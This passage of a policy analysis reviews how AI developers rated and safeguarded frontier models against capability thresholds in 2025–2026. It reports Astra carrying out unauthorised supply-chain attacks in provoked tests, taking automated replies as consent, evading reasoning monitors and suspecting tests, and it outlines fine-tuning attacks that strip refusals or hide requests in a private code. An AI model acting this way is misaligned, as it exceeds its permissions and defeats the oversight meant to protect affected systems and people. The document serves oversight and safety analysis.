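The comparison was also conservative in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open competitors, and so probably understated how dangerous those competitors could become. But this argument assumes that the competitors would improve at least as much with the same effort, which the study did not test. The researchers also say that benchmark scores could miss differences in how easily models can be fine-tuned. This may matter for gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

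Comparing each release with existing models can also justify a long series of small capability increases that together reach a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 points and the best open model scores 35. If each new release beats the previous best by 3 points, the fifth reaches the threshold, although every developer could truthfully say that its model added little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. They judged gpt-oss to be below High and close to existing open models, so it met both tests.

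The baseline has been rising quickly. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the newer gap applied to Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open model would match its cyber abilities between January and April 2027. That is a rough extrapolation from two models, and AISI found a somewhat longer gap on extended attacks. Still, a developer that relies on comparison with the baseline should expect that comparison to permit much more capable releases within a year.

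### What other open-weight developers reported in 2026

Other developers' published evidence is thinner. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, found large differences in safety practice and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on consumer hardware. According to its model card, reposted in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model was not capable enough to fall under Meta's frontier framework, but Meta assessed it anyway. On six chemistry and biology benchmarks, it scored below Kimi K3, a larger open model, and about the same as two models of its size. Meta rated its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower.

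Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for cyber and loss of control from the fact that Glimmer is generally weaker than Muse Spark, which had received the same ratings, rather than from tests of Glimmer itself. That inference is sound for the two models as Meta built them. It covers a fine-tuned Glimmer only if the tests of Muse Spark allowed for similar fine-tuning. The card describes no adversarial fine-tuning of Glimmer and refers readers to Meta's report on Muse Spark for its methods.

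The French company Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 through its own servers on 6 October 2026. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral planned to release the weights after completing security tests. It published them on 29 October under a licence that allows further training. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral acknowledged the model could make real attacks easier and claimed that it refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) describes the same figure more broadly, as an average over three tests of harmful requests.

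Under either description, the figure measures the released version, the weakness Wallace and colleagues had identified a year earlier. OpenAI trained gpt-oss, which had refused extensively, until it almost never refused, and someone with Mistral's weights could try the same. Mistral warns that the protections on its own servers don't transfer to copies that customers run themselves. Neither news.at nor the Russian report mentions a test of a version fine-tuned for harm, though Mistral's security tests may have included one.

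UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, before its weights were public (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The technology news site TechInformed reports that the model failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Removing refusals would add little on tasks the model already attempts, so these results are probably better evidence of its worst case than a refusal rate would be. They don't show how much cyber-specific fine-tuning would add.

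A search found no account of adversarial fine-tuning by Moonshot or Xiaomi, another Chinese developer of open models, but either company may still have done some.

### Fine-tuning on the company's servers

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads training examples, and the company trains and runs the modified version. This gives an attacker some of the power that access to the weights would, but the company keeps several means of control.

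| | Ordinary access | Hosted fine-tuning | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user weaken refusal training? | No, only find ways round it | Yes, if the company accepts the training examples | Yes |
| Do the company's classifiers still run? | Yes | Yes, if the company applies them to modified versions | Only if whoever runs the model installs them |
| Can the company look for misuse? | Yes, in the traffic it keeps | Yes, and in the training examples | Not on private copies |
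| Can it withdraw the model? | Yes | Yes | No |

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, says a company that hosts fine-tuning can screen the data customers send and mix in examples that reinforce safe behaviour. It found that neither protection works reliably once the weights are public. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its footnote, which concerns only unmoderated fine-tuning by untrusted users.

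Screening could still miss an attack in which every training example looks harmless. A customer might teach the model a private code and then make dangerous requests in that code, which the classifiers can't read. Safeguard tests therefore need to cover the fine-tuning service as well as the chat product, and to let red-teamers upload their own training examples. Unlike a developer that has published its weights, the company can still respond to any weaknesses they find by changing the screening, closing accounts or switching off the service.

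## What did developers decide when models reached thresholds?

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have released several models that had reached a capability threshold or might have. In most cases, the company decided that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but never established that it had. It then activated the safeguards and released the model. The main exception is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI concluded had reached Critical in cybersecurity and released two days after announcing the rating.

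### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time required its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for any model it had not shown to be far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time to Claude Opus 4, although it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed that level. It reported that it kept Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, on the second level, so it still relied on its tests to clear one of the two models.

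Preparation made the precaution easier to take. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started building the safeguards when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. Once the safeguards exist, applying them to a model that does not need them uses some computing power and causes some requests to be wrongly refused. If Anthropic had not built them, it would have had to delay the launch of Opus 4 or prove that the model was safe without them, and it would have had a strong motive to find the proof convincing.

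Anthropic's safeguards on Opus 4 consisted of classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen and more powerful ones that look for bypasses afterwards. Anthropic was most concerned about universal bypasses. It let some users work without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic's 2025 bounty study supports the general method, but the prototype in that study refused far too many requests to be a product, so the results do not transfer directly to the Opus 4 safeguards.

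ASL-3 also covers theft of the model's weights. On 14 May 2025, the month of the launch, Anthropic amended a footnote so that this part of the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change was public, and a company may well discover that a standard is unrealistic when it first tries to meet it, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement just as it was about to apply.

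### OpenAI's precautionary ratings in biology

OpenAI faced the same problem in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. The company treated the system as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had prepared beforehand. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards and wider testing, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

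More than a year later, OpenAI was still rating its best model on the same basis. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" in biology. To reach that conclusion, OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and hands-on knowledge. Because Astra sometimes refused to answer, OpenAI also calculated the score with every refusal counted as a correct answer.

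| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, but on the multiple-choice test only because refusals were counted as successes. That test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to about 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Counting refusals as successes is cautious because it gives an upper bound on how Astra would have scored without refusing, but it does not account for improvements from a better scaffold or fine-tuning.

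OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies of uplift might eventually overturn the model's High rating in biology. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to think they could, because novices with access to models did not finish the core tasks more often than novices without it. The High rating is therefore best read as a decision to risk overstating the model's capability rather than understating it.

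For the next threshold, Critical in biology, the company instead used four harder tasks, such as predicting how mutations change a protein. It ran at least three of them on both Astra and a low-refusal variant, and for one it states that it reports the higher result, which is a clear example of worst-case aggregation. Astra came closest on a task about viral packaging, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On two others the best scores were 0.40 against 0.60 and 0.45 against 0.75, and it also fell short on the fourth.

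OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need Critical safeguards in biology. This is consistent with how it treated the High level, because no test result exceeded its Critical threshold. But OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If the right threshold for viral packaging were 0.52, the same result would support requiring Critical safeguards. A finding that a model is below a threshold depends at least as much on where the company sets the threshold as on how hard it tested the model.

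### One model, two products

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it described as "the same underlying model". According to a copy of the system card, they have identical weights and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with extra protection against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. It limited Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted partners who defend critical software.

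Fable 5 scores close to Mythos 5 on subjects where the classifiers do not trigger, and close to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on subjects where they do. A member of the public who asks about a restricted subject without bypassing the classifiers therefore gets roughly the previous generation's ability.

This arrangement separates the two standards more clearly than any other launch. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so they have the same capabilities at full effort. Their residual risk differs because Anthropic relies on different claims about them. It claims that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from Fable 5, while for Mythos 5 it relies mostly on the claim that the people with access would not try. A universal bypass would undermine only the claim about Fable 5, and a stolen partner account would undermine only the claim about Mythos 5.

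It is less clear whether the model had reached a threshold. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks", but it did not link this to a particular threshold in its policy. In the system card, it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, though it accepted that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

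Anthropic had revised that threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the launch, "to better track the threat model of concern". This was the second time in about a year that it had changed a standard shortly before launching a model to which the standard applied. Neither change proves that the company acted so that it could release a model, because developers tend to find faults in a definition while working on a new model. Anthropic could show whether the revision affected its decision by publishing the model's rating under both the old and new wording.

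A government can also override a developer's decision. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, Anthropic suspended access to both products on 12 June after a US export-control directive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again describes one model in two forms with different safeguards. Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, which it treated as reaching the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds but not the higher.

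### GPT-6 Astra: how OpenAI reached the Critical rating

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It published this conclusion the next day, tightened security around the model and paused any work on it that did not meet the new requirements. By 1 September it had enough evidence to make the rating definite.

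A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, counting the best of five attempts at each flaw. OpenAI did not trust the result because Astra may have learned about these flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training cutoff. Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

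The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on a browser and an operating system. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

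Outside testers reported more mixed results. Irregular, a security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI has described two such targets in detail, and Irregular's results suggest that Astra failed against many others. Read strictly, this evidence could place Astra near the threshold but not over it. But each test gives only a lower bound on capability, and Astra succeeded twice without human help, in less than two days each time, so it is quite likely that it would succeed against others with more time. Given this uncertainty, rating the model Critical seems right, though the public evidence is less conclusive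 than the wording of the rating.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI's 2025 framework commits the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the necessary safeguards. Its actual pause was narrower. OpenAI says it paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer. It restarted the largest of these on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

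Whether this met the commitment depends on when the commitment began to apply. If it applied from 1 September, OpenAI clearly complied, since it had the safeguards by then. If a company must treat a threshold as reached once it cannot rule that out, the commitment applied from 7 August, and compliance is harder to show. OpenAI can still point out that the text requires it to *specify* safeguards, not to finish building them, and that on 7 August it already had requirements for judging each piece of work. It then paused the work that fell short and let the rest continue.

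That reading is defensible, but it makes the commitment weak, because a company could specify its safeguards on the day it discovers the problem and never stop. Outsiders also can't judge whether the safeguards amounted to a Critical standard, because OpenAI described the controls it applied to Astra but didn't publish a general standard for models at that level. The Hugging Face incident was a second cause of the pause, so it is impossible to tell how much the rating alone would have achieved.

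OpenAI began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, including during training. The monitoring requires an estimated 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and required new versions to pass alignment tests before employees could use them. These measures address the danger that a model able to break into well-defended systems may do so while its developer is still training it, which a rule about customers would not cover.

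### What backed Astra's safeguards

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. However, OpenAI limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack, and Astra with Daybreak Blue completed 92%. For simulated attacks of the kind security teams commission, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

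Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber bypass attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI generated the attempts with automated attackers that had targeted earlier models, and half came from an attacker it had not used in training Astra. The test covers only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers around it. If bypass methods succeeded independently, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 59% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.915¹⁰), so preventing misuse still depends heavily on the classifiers.

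OpenAI accounts for this in another test, where an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers over a conversation. Astra passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI thus applies the worst-case rule to safeguards and states the attacker's budget. Astra did better on this test than earlier models.

OpenAI also attacked the complete system. One part of its automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, and the attackers could see the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, neither of which customers can see. Old bypasses no longer produced working exploits, but the search found new ones that elicited help with exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. Four private red-teaming companies then found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

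Those criteria improve on a simple count of bypasses. OpenAI first checks how much prohibited help a bypass unlocks. It then runs the V8 test through the bypass to measure how much of the model's capability remains, because a bypass that evades the classifiers but badly degrades the model's performance is of little use to an attacker. Testing capability through an actual attack also avoids the main weakness of the method OpenAI dropped after its 2023 beta.

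In biology, the outside group SecureBio found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Another layer monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is acting on its own against the user's wishes, and can stop a task. But it runs while Astra works and doesn't check each step first, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some requests from customers' software, it can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation. OpenAI also found that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor could, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. The company released Astra mainly because it judged the model less likely to misbehave in the first place.

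### AISI's test with the classifiers off

That judgement makes AISI's results important. AISI tested the model before its release but published the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after it. Its researchers tested whether Astra would attack software outside a hacking exercise. They gave it very hard exercises in a simulated environment where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

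The 29.2% comes from a test designed to provoke the behaviour, so it is not the chance that Astra will do this for a customer. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI designed to block such activity, and had built the scenario around recent incidents. Few customers set a model a nearly impossible hacking task with an apparently open connection. Other AI models simulated the internet, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only because it knew that no real system was at stake, the result would be weak evidence of how it would treat real systems. AISI does not think this can be assumed, because models in earlier incidents had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

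The rate also depended heavily on the test conditions. In AISI results that OpenAI included in the system card, Astra completed or attempted such out-of-scope activity in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra frequently asked for permission and received an automated message telling it to use its judgement, which it sometimes took as consent.

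The test measures how far the model's own restraint can be trusted, and its result conflicts with OpenAI's evidence. In a similar trap that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Both findings can be true, since Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of trespass but not another. AISI makes a related point that past incidents help testers design good tests but do not reveal new kinds of failure. Ordinary users run the model with classifiers and monitoring that guard against this behaviour, so the result matters more for people who run it with fewer restrictions, including OpenAI's own researchers.

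### After Astra

On 22 September, OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It treated both as High in cybersecurity and biology, and gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models rather than the stronger set it had built for Astra.

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November, about two weeks before AISI published a new test of it on 1 December. The test, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident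 that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is above roughly 78%.

The models received only a general goal and devised new techniques to reach it, which looks like evidence for the second route to Critical and supports the rating OpenAI had given Astra three months earlier. The evidence is not conclusive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security team was responding, AISI had turned off one important Windows defence, and a setup error let the models start further inside the network than intended. A typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so most attackers who could get the model without its safeguards could afford such a run.

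OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the product has stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests, and that wider access requires an additional safety review. The published accounts of the test and OpenAI's reply give no threshold rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, so they don't show whether the company repeated the full procedure it followed in August.

### How often was a threshold merely not ruled out?

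| Launch | Threshold | How the company treated it | What it released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3, weapons of mass destruction | Not ruled out, so safeguards applied | Public release with classifiers; exemptions for some users |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biology | Treated as reached, as a precaution | Release to ChatGPT subscribers with biology safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Judged not reached | Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards; Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
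| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | High, biology | Treated as reached, as a precaution | Public release; more help for vetted research organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | Not ruled out in August, judged reached in September | Public release with restrictions; advanced functions for a few testers |

Three of the five ratings in the table were purely precautionary, and a fourth began that way. OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity, for a model it released in February 2026, was also precautionary. This suggests that the companies usually follow the cautious rule in their frameworks when the safeguards are ready. The table includes no launch for which safeguards were still a year away, so it doesn't show whether the companies would follow the rule in that situation.

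Risk ratings can rest on very different evidence. OpenAI rates Astra High in biology because it could not show that the model was below that threshold, and Critical in cybersecurity because it saw the model break into a current browser. A reader who saw only the ratings might think OpenAI had equally strong evidence for both.

### Did production evidence change any decision?

Before it released Astra, OpenAI trained and tested refusals partly on requests from production traffic, and it tested its misuse monitors on a mix of difficult real cases and invented ones. Because it chose these cases for their difficulty, the scores do not estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use, as the company warns.

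OpenAI also simulated Astra's deployment on 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, much as Williams and colleagues had done for earlier models. A monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could have made Astra behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI found a similar gap in flags after removing the cases where either model had voiced such a suspicion. The result supported the claim that Astra was better aligned, but OpenAI does not state that a worse result would have stopped the launch.

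The clearest influence came from use inside the company. OpenAI reports that running Astra internally shaped the safeguards for customers, including the new monitoring system. The Hugging Face incident had a larger effect, leading directly to the pause in training, but it happened during a test, not in production. The public record does not show that measurements of customer traffic changed a threshold rating or led a developer to decide against a planned release for any of these launches.
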